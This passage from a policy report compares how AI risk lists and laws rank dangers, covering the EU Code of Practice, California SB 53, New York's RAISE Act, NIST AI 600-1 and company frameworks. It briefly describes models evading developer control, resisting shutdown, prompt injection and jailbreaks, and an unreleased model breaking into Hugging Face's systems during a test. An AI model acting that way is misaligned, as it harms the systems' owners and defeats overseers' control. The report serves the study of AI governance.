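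Sorting by use favours severity, because lawmakers chose areas where a bad decision can deprive someone of a job, a home or their freedom. The method works without a record of past losses, and a company can usually find its tier before it builds anything. But the tier ignores differences between products with the same use, so a hiring tool that screens 50 applicants a year gets the same label as one that screens 50 million.

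### Named risks in the EU's Code of Practice

The same general-purpose model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for flaws in a bank's software, so the AI Act has separate rules for such models. The strictest of these apply to models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change the threshold (European Commission, 2025).

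The amount of computing is a rough guide to how capable a model is, but it doesn't show which dangers a company should look for. The Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign as a way of meeting their obligations, identifies those dangers. Independent experts led the drafting for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) requires signatories to assess four named risks for each model with systemic risk.

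| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A model makes it much easier to cause an attack or accident, or makes the result much worse |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | A model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | A model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

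These four probably explain why OpenAI's list for its legal duties includes manipulation and loss of control.

Signatories also have to search for other systemic risks. They start from five broad types of harm, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then look at the characteristics of each possible risk. Three characteristics are essential:

1. The risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models.
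2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. Its effects can spread at scale through the products and services that depend on the model.

Six others strengthen the case: the risk grows with a model's capability, grows with its number of users, develops quickly, sets off further harms, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause a great deal of damage.

Two companies could disagree about whether to include emotional dependence on chatbots without either obviously misreading the Code. Such dependence can affect public health, and it spreads through every companion app built on a popular model. But people also become attached to much weaker chatbots, so one company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and leave it out. Another could argue that it is, because better models hold more convincing conversations, and include it.

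Likelihood is not one of the nine characteristics. Signatories estimate probability as well as severity later, when they analyse the risks they have selected. The selection favours severity, with some extra weight on permanence and speed. Unlike OpenAI, the Code allows a danger onto the list even if no one has a good evaluation for it.

### How the Code's list changed between drafts

The drafters began with a longer list of named risks. The first draft had a section called "Taxonomy of systemic risks", which appears as a heading in the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024).

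| Version | Named risks |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, but without a separate entry for automated AI research |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The same, but with discrimination moved to a list of optional risks |
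| Final version, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft, with a compulsory search for others |

Discrimination probably lost its place on the list because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and even a simple credit-scoring program can discriminate on a large scale. The Act also deals with much discrimination through its high-risk tier, though those duties don't yet apply. Automated AI research was probably dropped because it leads to other harms but isn't a harm in itself. The final Code treats the ability to automate research as a possible source of systemic risk.

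In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act objected that the draft let companies choose whether to assess threats to fundamental rights and democracy. The final version partly meets their objection by requiring companies to look for these threats. But each company still decides whether the threats count as systemic, and it has less work to do if it decides they don't. The four named risks count as systemic without such a decision, so they rank higher in practice.

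The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also replaced key performance indicators with more precise reporting commitments. The indicators would have given outsiders fixed measures of whether companies were keeping their promises. As a result, readers of a company's reports can see what it decided about a risk more easily than they can compare that company with others.

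The Code isn't part of the statute, so the Commission can arrange a revision without new legislation, and a fifth named risk could be added to the Code faster than a ninth area to Annex III. But the Code has less force than the statute. Companies can refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve such a code through a formal implementing act, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect".

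### A damage threshold in California

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a damage threshold for the "catastrophic risk" it covers. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Summaries sometimes shorten the definition. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, for example, mentions deaths but not injuries.

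The size of the harm isn't enough by itself. The damage has to arise from a single incident, as an analysis by the California Assembly notes, and it has to happen by one of three routes:

1. The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
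3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant asks a frontier model to work out a safe pressure limit. The model makes a mistake, the engineer approves the figure, and an explosion kills 120 people. This single incident kills more than twice the number of people in the definition's threshold. But the risk of such an accident falls outside the definition, because nobody was making a weapon, a person was supervising the model, and the model stayed under its user's control. It would probably fall outside even without the engineer, because an unintentional error isn't murder or assault.

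The next table applies the definition to some other invented cases, assuming that each was foreseeable.

| Case | Damage | Within the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a nerve agent | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A model escapes its developer's control and wrecks several data centres in one attack | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model through every step of an attack on a hospital network | 60 deaths | Probably not, because a person directed the model |
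| A model gives expert help with 12 separate nerve-agent attacks | 40 deaths in each, 480 in total | No, because no single incident is large enough |

The hospital case is the most surprising, because a skilled criminal with an obedient model is central to the companies' own threat models for cyberattacks. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the cyberattacks covered by the law as "autonomous", which excludes many attacks directed by a person. The case would probably qualify if the model gave the criminal the same help but then chose and attacked the targets by itself.

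The definition also excludes harm from information that people could easily find without an AI model. This resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be net new, and it means developers don't have to plan for harm from information already available in sources such as chemistry textbooks.

A damage threshold prioritises severity more explicitly than the EU's tiers do. The definition accounts for likelihood only through the words "foreseeable and material", without giving a percentage. Above the threshold, it treats 51 deaths the same as 5 million, so it doesn't help a company decide which catastrophe to work on first.

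The number is a political choice. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people. That would have excluded the nerve-agent attack that killed 60. No evidence about AI could show that 50 is right and 100 is wrong. Still, everyone can read a fixed number, and a company can't lower its own standard when a profitable model gets close to the threshold. The law also applies to few companies, about five to eight by Brookings' estimate.

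The list of routes sensibly narrows the law further. Without it, a developer might have to plan for every large accident in which somebody had asked a chatbot for advice. But the list reflects what lawmakers feared in 2025, and only the legislature can extend it. Each year from 2027, a state department will recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

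### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 had its own definition of "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's. The compromise used much of the California text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendments align the two states' laws.

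The amended Act uses California's threshold of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, so it covers smaller disasters. But it also adopts California's routes, one of which is narrower than the route it replaced. The original bill covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If the model at the chemical plant had set the pressure limit without an engineer and ignored obvious warnings, the original bill might have covered the explosion. The amended Act probably doesn't cover it, even though its threshold is lower.

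This change is easy to miss in a summary that gives only the numbers, because lawmakers can halve a damage threshold and still exclude harms that the older text included.

A shared definition is cheaper for companies to follow, but New York's list now also has any gaps that California's has. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office can use these rules to ask developers for more detail, but an agency can't normally rewrite a definition that the legislature put in the statute, so adding a new route to catastrophe would probably require another bill.

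### Twelve risks without an order

When the EU adopted its binding Act, most other regulators had produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, observes. NIST's profile for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, is one of the most detailed of these voluntary documents. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its general framework, and it names 12 risks:

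- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
- information security
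- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with parts and data from suppliers

NIST listed the 12 risks in its profile in alphabetical order of their original names, so weapons coming first doesn't mean they matter most. NIST also suggests more than 200 actions to address the risks. A small company that can take only 20 of them has to rank the risks itself.

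Leung (2026), in *NIST AI 600-1*, did this for banks and other financial firms, and chose confabulation, harmful bias and the value chain as immediate priorities. A bank can be liable for what its chatbot makes up, it can break lending laws if its model discriminates, and it usually depends on another company's model. Help with weapons wasn't among the top three, which is sensible for a bank, but a company that sells AI tools for designing proteins would need a different order.

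An unranked list can suit every organisation because it favours none of the criteria. NIST also avoids having to defend ranking bias above privacy, or the reverse. But outsiders cannot say that an organisation's order is wrong, and the organisation can easily put the most expensive risks last.

Letting each organisation rank its own risks also works badly for harms that fall on other people. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI service in a way that does $10,000 of environmental damage to the public and exposes the company to a $50,000 privacy claim. If each company ranks risks by its own losses, it will put privacy first and may never address the environmental damage, which totals $10 million across all the companies.

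NIST can add or remove a risk by publishing a new version or another profile, without waiting for a legislature. Leung described the 2024 profile as still active in April 2026, while NIST was revising its main framework on White House orders. If NIST made matching changes to the profile, the three entries most likely to be affected would be information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, which make up a quarter of the list.

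NIST's preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, published in December 2025, also proposes priority levels for security measures. Ranking measures is easier than ranking harms, because security teams can agree to fix access controls first without agreeing on whether a data leak is worse than a biased decision.

### Grades in China and a matrix in Britain

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, proposes grading AI risks from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how many people it reaches. These factors mostly indicate how severe a failure could be, so the method gives severity more weight than likelihood.

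Grading by scale avoids one weakness of the EU's tiers. A medical chatbot with 10,000 users could receive a low grade and move up when it reached 100 million, even if its purpose hadn't changed. But a company would need to know how the three factors combine, and the framework gives principles for this instead of a formula. The framework isn't binding law. The committee can add risks by revising it, as it did a year after the first version.

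Britain's National Risk Register covers dangers from floods to terrorism and plots them on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning a severe but plausible version of the event, and estimate how likely that version is. Because the matrix shows likelihood and impact separately, a reader who cares more about severity can look at the highest-impact risks first. The government can add a risk without legislation.

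The register assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years and of accidents over five, so an accident can get a higher likelihood rating than an attack that is just as likely in any given year. If each has a 2% chance of happening in any year, the attack has about a 4% chance over two years, which puts it in the register's 1% to 5% band. The accident has about a 10% chance over five years, which puts it in the next band up, 5% to 25%.

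The British government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually makes other dangers worse. It analyses such risks separately, so AI has no position of its own on this matrix. AI-assisted attacks can still move cyberattacks higher on the matrix, but it doesn't show how AI as a whole compares with a pandemic.

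## Comparing lists that disagree

A risk can rank first on one list and be missing from another even if the makers of both lists agree on every fact about it. A reader can work out what kind of conflict it is before deciding that one list is wrong.

### Five questions to ask in order

| Question | What to check | A conflict it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Do the lists cover the same systems, victims and period? | AI is 30th on the World Economic Forum's two-year ranking and 5th on its ten-year ranking |
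| 2. Category boundaries | Is the danger on the other list under another name, or inside a broader entry? | Disinformation came third among experts' top concerns, but would probably have come first if merged with loss of consensus reality |
| 3. Criterion | Do the makers rank by the same thing, with the same minimum size of harm? | False information is fifth of 24 risks by mean severity, but eighth at best by chance of catastrophe |
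| 4. Evidence | Did the makers use the same kinds of evidence, from about the same date? | OWASP's voters put misinformation near the bottom, and recorded incidents put it near the top |
| 5. Belief about the facts | If everything else matched, would the makers still expect different things to happen? | Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do |

The order matters because people can't usefully compare probabilities until they mean the same event. If one person puts the chance of an "AI catastrophe" at 2% and another at 20%, they may have different catastrophes in mind.

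Suppose fraud ranks first on a bank's list of AI risks and ninth on a government's. Five of the eight risks above it on the government's list, such as new weapons, are outside the bank's scope, and without them fraud is fourth. The government also ranked by severity, while the bank ranked by likelihood. When the government reorders its list by likelihood, fraud rises to second, behind data leaks. If the bank and the government have the same records and still disagree about whether leaks or fraud will be more common next year, their disagreement is factual, and next year's cases can show who was right.

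Two lists that differ in scope or categories can both be right. Lists use different criteria because people value different things or have different decisions to make. When the makers used different evidence, they can start by sharing what they have. If they still disagree after that, they hold different beliefs, and this is the only kind of disagreement that new evidence about AI could settle.

A simple test for the fifth question is to describe one event, with a size and a date, and ask both list makers how likely it is. For example, an AI agent might cause more than $1 billion of losses in a single incident before 2029. If both say the chance is about 5%, they have no factual dispute about that event, even if one ranks the danger first and the other leaves it out.

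### Where each list draws its damage line

Lists of catastrophic risks often include a minimum amount of harm in their criteria. This minimum varies widely across four documents. In the three that give numbers, reaching either the human or the financial figure is enough.

| Document | Human harm | Financial harm | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None |
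| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Harm arises from a single incident |
| MIT-led survey (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion | Harm by 2030; global democratic collapse and similar harms also count |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No number | No number | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems |

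OpenAI set a high threshold for catastrophic risk in its *Preparedness Framework* so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements and notes there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents. A low threshold in a company's legal document is therefore a poor guide to what the company itself considers catastrophic.

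The survey requires the most deaths and the *Preparedness Framework* requires the largest financial loss, so no threshold is the strictest in every respect. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the *Preparedness Framework* equates one death with a loss of $100 million. The equivalent figure is $20 million for the *Frontier Governance Framework* and $100,000 for the survey. Nobody proposed these figures as the value of a life, but the highest is 1,000 times the lowest, so financial losses count for much more relative to deaths under the survey's threshold than under the *Preparedness Framework*'s.

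Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a region's power grid for two weeks in winter. In one version, 3,000 people die and losses total $8 billion. In the other, backup heating keeps everyone alive, but losses total $150 billion.

| Document | 3,000 deaths, $8 billion | No deaths, $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *Preparedness Framework* | Over the line | Under the line |
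| *Frontier Governance Framework* | Over the line | Over the line |
| MIT-led survey | Severe, one level below catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Probably not catastrophic | Unclear |

OpenAI's main framework and the survey count different versions as the catastrophe, though nobody disputes what happened. Under Anthropic's definition, the second version is a catastrophe only if the loss destabilised the world economy, which is a matter of judgement. Because the definition gives no number, Anthropic can consider harms that are hard to count, but outsiders have more difficulty checking its decisions.

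The single-incident condition can matter as much as the numbers. If the agent instead caused 100 separate blackouts that killed 30 people each, the total would still be 3,000, but no incident would reach 50. The *Preparedness Framework* has no such condition. (OpenAI's legal definition gives the 50-death line as one example of what it includes, so the company could choose to count the blackouts there too.)

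### Prompt injection

OWASP ranks prompt injection first, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no threshold for it. Much of this disagreement comes from the lists' different scopes. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward one customer's email is a problem for OWASP's readers but far too small for a list of dangers that could kill thousands.

The categories also differ. Prompt injection is a way of causing harm, while the companies mostly name their categories after a dangerous ability or its result. They treat prompt injection as a threat to their safeguards. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its developer's restrictions, is a form of prompt injection in the broad sense. Anthropic, for example, screens for jailbreaks with classifiers and pays outsiders who find new ones. It wants its own testers to be better at finding them than all the participants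 in its established reward programmes combined.

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a model for help with a biological weapon, the safeguards fail for 2% of them, and one in 10,000 of those who get help causes a disaster. The expected number of disasters is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.002 per year.

If a new jailbreak raises the failure rate to 20%, the expected number rises tenfold, to 0.02. The company would record the whole increase under biological weapons, although prompt injection caused it.

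Experts in the MIT-led survey rated AI security vulnerabilities, a broader category that includes prompt injection. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts considered finance and insurance highly vulnerable to these vulnerabilities being exploited, but did not place the category among the five most severe risks. An attack can be a leading concern for a bank's security team without being among the most severe risks AI poses to the world.

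OWASP and the companies also use different evidence. OWASP used votes and incidents, while the companies mostly test what their models can do. But their documents don't show that they disagree about how common prompt injection is or how hard it is to stop. A company could expect millions of prompt injection attempts next year and still have no reason to make prompt injection a separate category.

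### Power centralization and competitive dynamics

The MIT-led survey's experts ranked competitive dynamics joint first by severity and power centralization fourth, but no company tracks either as a separate risk.

Company frameworks mainly cover what a model can do, but these two dangers also depend on markets and governments. A company can test whether its model helps someone design a virus, but no test will show how much of the economy the model's owner will control in 2030. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on a model can't resolve the causes of concentrated power, which include economies of scale in computing. They assign the problem to competition policy, labour protections and other forms of governance.

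The criteria differ too. OpenAI's damage threshold covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, while the survey also includes damage to democracy. Suppose AI moves $300 billion a year from millions of workers to the owners of one company, and the economy's total output stays the same. This might not meet OpenAI's threshold, because there may be no overall economic damage. An expert could still call it catastrophic if the owners used the money to take control of the government.

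Anthropic's categories cover part of this danger. Its threshold for automated research applies to fields where fast progress could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers show even insiders with the most access won't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. It says the controls will probably have to restrict even a company's chief executive. These measures would do more against a sudden seizure of power than against a slow rise in market share.

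Competitive dynamics is harder to place because it causes other dangers. In the survey's definition, a race makes companies more likely to release unsafe systems. If one of those systems attacks a power grid, OpenAI would count the harm under cybersecurity, but the experts could reasonably count it under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, or dangerous capabilities.

Competition affects the companies' policies even though it isn't on their lists. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. It now separates the measures it plans to take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. It cites a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful developers paused and others didn't.

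In an invented example, a delay for more testing costs a company $1 billion in lost sales and reduces society's expected loss by $5 billion. Only $50 million of that saving goes to the company, so the delay is worthwhile for society but leaves the company $950 million worse off. If every rival had to delay too, the company would lose fewer sales and might choose differently. Saeri and colleagues make the same general argument for rules and liability that would bring developers' incentives closer to the public's.

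The companies may also have left these dangers out because they believe they are unlikely, but their silence is weak evidence of that. A company that tracked power centralization would have to treat its own commercial success as a possible hazard, so it has an obvious interest in leaving the subject to someone else. The experts, however, rated the developers of general-purpose AI, alongside governments and regulators, as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of the 24 risks.

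### Discrimination

Discrimination is one of the main reasons the EU classes uses such as hiring and credit as high-risk, yet neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes it among its catastrophic risks. This is partly because the EU's tiers cover ordinary software as well as the most advanced models. A simple program can reject applicants unfairly without any of the abilities that the companies test for.

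Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the criterion each list uses. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 200,000 people in a year, and each loses $10,000 in wages. The $2 billion total is twice the figure in OpenAI's legal document, but it comes from 200,000 separate decisions rather than one incident. It is about a hundredth of the minimum in the *Preparedness Framework*, yet it counts as severe on the survey's scale. EU lawmakers counted harm to fundamental rights directly, so they didn't need to convert unfair treatment into dollars or deaths.

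In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave every one of the 24 risks, including discrimination, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical mitigations. But the experts were counting damage to civil rights and could add up losses over five years. An OpenAI employee could accept their estimate and still find that discrimination didn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The survey by itself therefore doesn't show that the companies are wrong to leave discrimination out.

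Both companies deal with smaller harms elsewhere, so they mostly disagree about which harms belong in the process that can delay or stop a model. Better data on hiring software would show how many people it treats unfairly, but not how many unfair rejections matter as much as one death.

### AI self-improvement

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but OWASP's list has no entry for it. The difference in scope is enough to explain the omission. A business that builds a customer-service assistant usually rents its model from another company, and nothing it does to secure the assistant will slow down AI research. Nobody asked OWASP's voters to rank this danger, so its absence from the list doesn't mean they think it is small.

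Lists that do include self-improvement put it in different categories:

| List | Where self-improvement appears |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | A Tracked Category of its own |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Part of loss of control |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The main focus of the automated research threshold |
| MIT-led survey (Saeri and colleagues) | Part of dangerous capabilities, as "AI development" |
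| OWASP's top ten | No entry |

The survey's top-ranked category combines AI development with seven other abilities. Experts gave one estimate for the whole category, so their answers don't show how much of the danger comes from AI development. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that experts ranked self-improvement first, because they ranked only the category that includes it.

OpenAI's legal document can mislead in the opposite way. It includes self-improvement under loss of control, and OpenAI describes all its levels for loss of control as exploratory except those for self-improvement. A quick reader might still think the company had dropped self-improvement, because none of the document's four main risks has that name.

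This case does involve a factual dispute about how much AI systems that do AI research would speed up progress. The dispute isn't between OWASP and the companies, though. Two people can agree on scope, categories and a damage threshold and still disagree about the speedup. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Suppose a research project takes 12 months, and AI makes the human part of the work ten times as fast but can't speed up the experiments, which need computer time. If the human work and the experiments each take six months, the project takes 0.6 + 6 = 6.6 months with AI, which is only 1.8 times as fast. If the human work takes 11 months and the experiments take one, the project takes 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 months with AI, which is 5.7 times as fast. Someone who believes the first split has much less reason to fear a sudden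 acceleration than someone who believes the second. AI companies could help settle which split is more accurate by publishing how long each part of their research takes and how those times change.

### What crosswalks match

A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries on one list with entries on another. OWASP's 2026 top ten includes one, which SC Media says covers nine outside frameworks and taxonomies. OWASP's much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists with controls, meaning measures that reduce a risk, in 25 frameworks.

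The frameworks contain different kinds of entries, so a match can mean several things:

| Framework | What its entries describe | What a match can tell a security team |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for attacking AI systems | How someone might exploit the weakness |
| CWE | Common types of software flaw | What to look for in the code |
| NIST's AI framework | Tasks for managing AI risks | Who in the organisation has work to do |
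| EU AI Act | Legal duties | Which duty might be relevant |

For example, *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide that uses OWASP's 2025 list, matches prompt injection with ATLAS technique AML.T0051. A team that lists prompt injection as a problem can then look up how attackers carry it out. Crosswalks also save work, because a company that has already added a control for one framework can see which OWASP risks the control helps with.

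But ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques, and its technique numbers aren't scores, so the match doesn't give AML.T0051 a rank. NIST lists its 12 generative AI risks alphabetically, so a match with the first one doesn't give a rank either.

Even when both lists are ranked, an item's rank depends on what else is on its list. If someone added 14 wider dangers, such as war and unemployment, to OWASP's ten and kept the ten in their original order, prompt injection could rank anywhere from first to fifteenth, even though its position relative to data leaks hadn't changed.

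One entry on a list can match several entries on another. If prompt injection has an expected loss of $10 million, it ranks above a data leak with an expected loss of $7 million. If another list divides prompt injection into three techniques with expected losses of $5 million, $3 million and $2 million, the data leak ranks above all three. The two lists can therefore put different risks first even if a crosswalk matches all their entries correctly.

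Entries with the same name may describe different dangers. OWASP ranks misinformation seventh and uses the term for a model's wrong answers that people or programs rely on. The World Economic Forum ranks misinformation second on its two-year list and includes propaganda that spreads through a whole society. A company that moved misinformation to second place in its software security plan because of the Forum's ranking would be preparing for the wrong problem.

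When a crosswalk matches a risk to a legal requirement, developers still have to check whether the requirement applies to their system. The same prompt injection flaw could exist in hiring software and in a shop's chatbot. A crosswalk can direct both developers to a requirement for high-risk systems, but only the hiring software is in the EU's high-risk tier.

Counting how many frameworks a risk matches is also a poor way to rank it. A risk with matches in 20 of OWASP's 25 frameworks isn't necessarily worse than one with matches in five. It may just be older, so more of the frameworks' authors had heard of it when they were writing.

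Crosswalks are better at finding gaps, but which gaps they find depends on the list they start from. OWASP suggests using its crosswalk to find risks that a company's controls don't cover. That crosswalk starts from security vulnerabilities, so it will never show power centralization as a gap, however many frameworks OWASP adds. OWASP has also matched its agentic list in both directions with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A two-way crosswalk can show what each list lacks that the other includes, but it can't show a danger missing from both.

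## What a top rank changes in engineering and in regulation

When a company works on a risk that a list ranks highly, the list may have prompted the work, or the company and the list's makers may have responded to the same worry. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, for example, and OpenAI has made its models much better at resisting it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which attackers hid malicious instructions in outside content. The model's average success rate in resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by a factor of about 18. This doesn't show that OWASP's list caused the improvement. OpenAI sells agents that read web pages and act on what they find, so it had a strong reason to do the work anyway.

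The evidence that a list changed a company's behavior is stronger if the company named the list as its reason, or did something that only the list required. Comparing companies that face the same list also helps, because if only one changes what it does, the list probably isn't the whole explanation.

### Manipulation on and off the lists

OpenAI, Google and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice have all put persuasion or manipulation on a risk list, and OpenAI has also removed it from one.

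| Date | What happened | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion | OpenAI may not release a model that still rates High with its safeguards on |
| November 2024 | The first draft of the EU Code names persuasion and manipulation | None yet |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | The framework no longer sets a level that blocks release |
| July 2025 | The final Code names harmful manipulation | Signatories must assess it |
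| September 2025 | Google adds a critical level for harmful manipulation | A model that reaches it needs a safety review before launch |
| May 2026 | OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its legal document | No level that would block release |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave persuasion the same status as its other three risk categories, weapons, cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could remove almost all of that effort. A model would be rated Medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, High if it could match someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

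OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models that rated Medium or below with their safeguards on. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and released the model. The persuasion category led to tests and a published rating, and it would have blocked a model that rated above Medium even with safeguards on.

When OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, it wrote that the risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It didn't say which of its five tests persuasion failed, and it cited no finding that models had become less persuasive. The change in criteria seems to explain the removal better than any change in the danger. The new definition of severe harm required thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and harm to an election is hard to express in those terms.

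Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework, and that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argued that OpenAI should still track it. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also persuade the people who were supposed to organise society's response.

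OpenAI still prohibited using its products for political campaigning and investigated influence operations. These measures mostly deal with misuse after release. They can stop a customer from running a propaganda campaign, but they don't establish when a model is too persuasive to sell.

The EU's drafters had included manipulation in every draft of the Code since November 2024, but OpenAI still dropped persuasion in April 2025. The Code wasn't final then, and nobody had to follow it.

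### What the law changed at Google and OpenAI

Google added its manipulation level two months after the EU published the final Code, which Google signed. Google's documents mostly point to earlier research on manipulation as the cause, although the timing suggests that the Code may have influenced the company. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new level built on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its description of the danger on an April 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, published seven months before the first draft of the Code.

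Google also names several influences on the April 2026 version of its framework, including British government guidance, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's plan for complying with California's law, but not the EU Code. However, companies don't always give every reason for a decision, and the Gemini report uses some of the Code's vocabulary, such as "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". Most likely, Google's research made a manipulation level possible and the Code made it more attractive to add one that autumn.

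OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code, but OpenAI put manipulation in a separate legal document, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for it. If the Code had been enough to make a company add manipulation to its main framework, all three should have done so.

Google's new entry led to testing. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports that, according to a Google DeepMind representative, the company had developed a new set of evaluations. Google DeepMind (2026) later confirmed that it used its manipulation evaluations on Gemini 3 Pro. The model was more manipulative than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it stayed below the level at which Google would look more closely. The entry therefore didn't change the decision to release the model.

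El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of manipulation, when a model gets around a person's reasoning, from harm caused by the outcome, such as lost money or damage to democracy. Google DeepMind counts only outcome harm in its framework, so a model that tricked a million people into a harmless belief would be no closer to the critical level.

The law's influence is much clearer in OpenAI's case. When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. Of the two, only the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, includes manipulation.

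But OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks in that document. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and describes three tiers of capability for each. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing before release, and its approach in 2025 was already similar.

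OpenAI promises not to release any model whose remaining systemic risk is unacceptable, and that promise covers manipulation. But without tiers, neither its staff nor a regulator can show that a model has reached a defined level of persuasive ability. In effect, the law made OpenAI name the risk and explain itself in public, but it did not restore the 2023 rule that could have stopped a release.

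### What OpenAI's framework prescribed for Astra

Cybersecurity was already one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability in the summer of 2026. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its products would have prevented the break-in, but they were not on during the test. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models in use inside the company. It did not monitor every test in which a model used tools, and the break-in occurred in this gap.

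OpenAI then had to apply its highest level for the first time, to a different model called Astra. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day. The table compares the framework with what followed.

| What the framework prescribed or expected | What OpenAI did |
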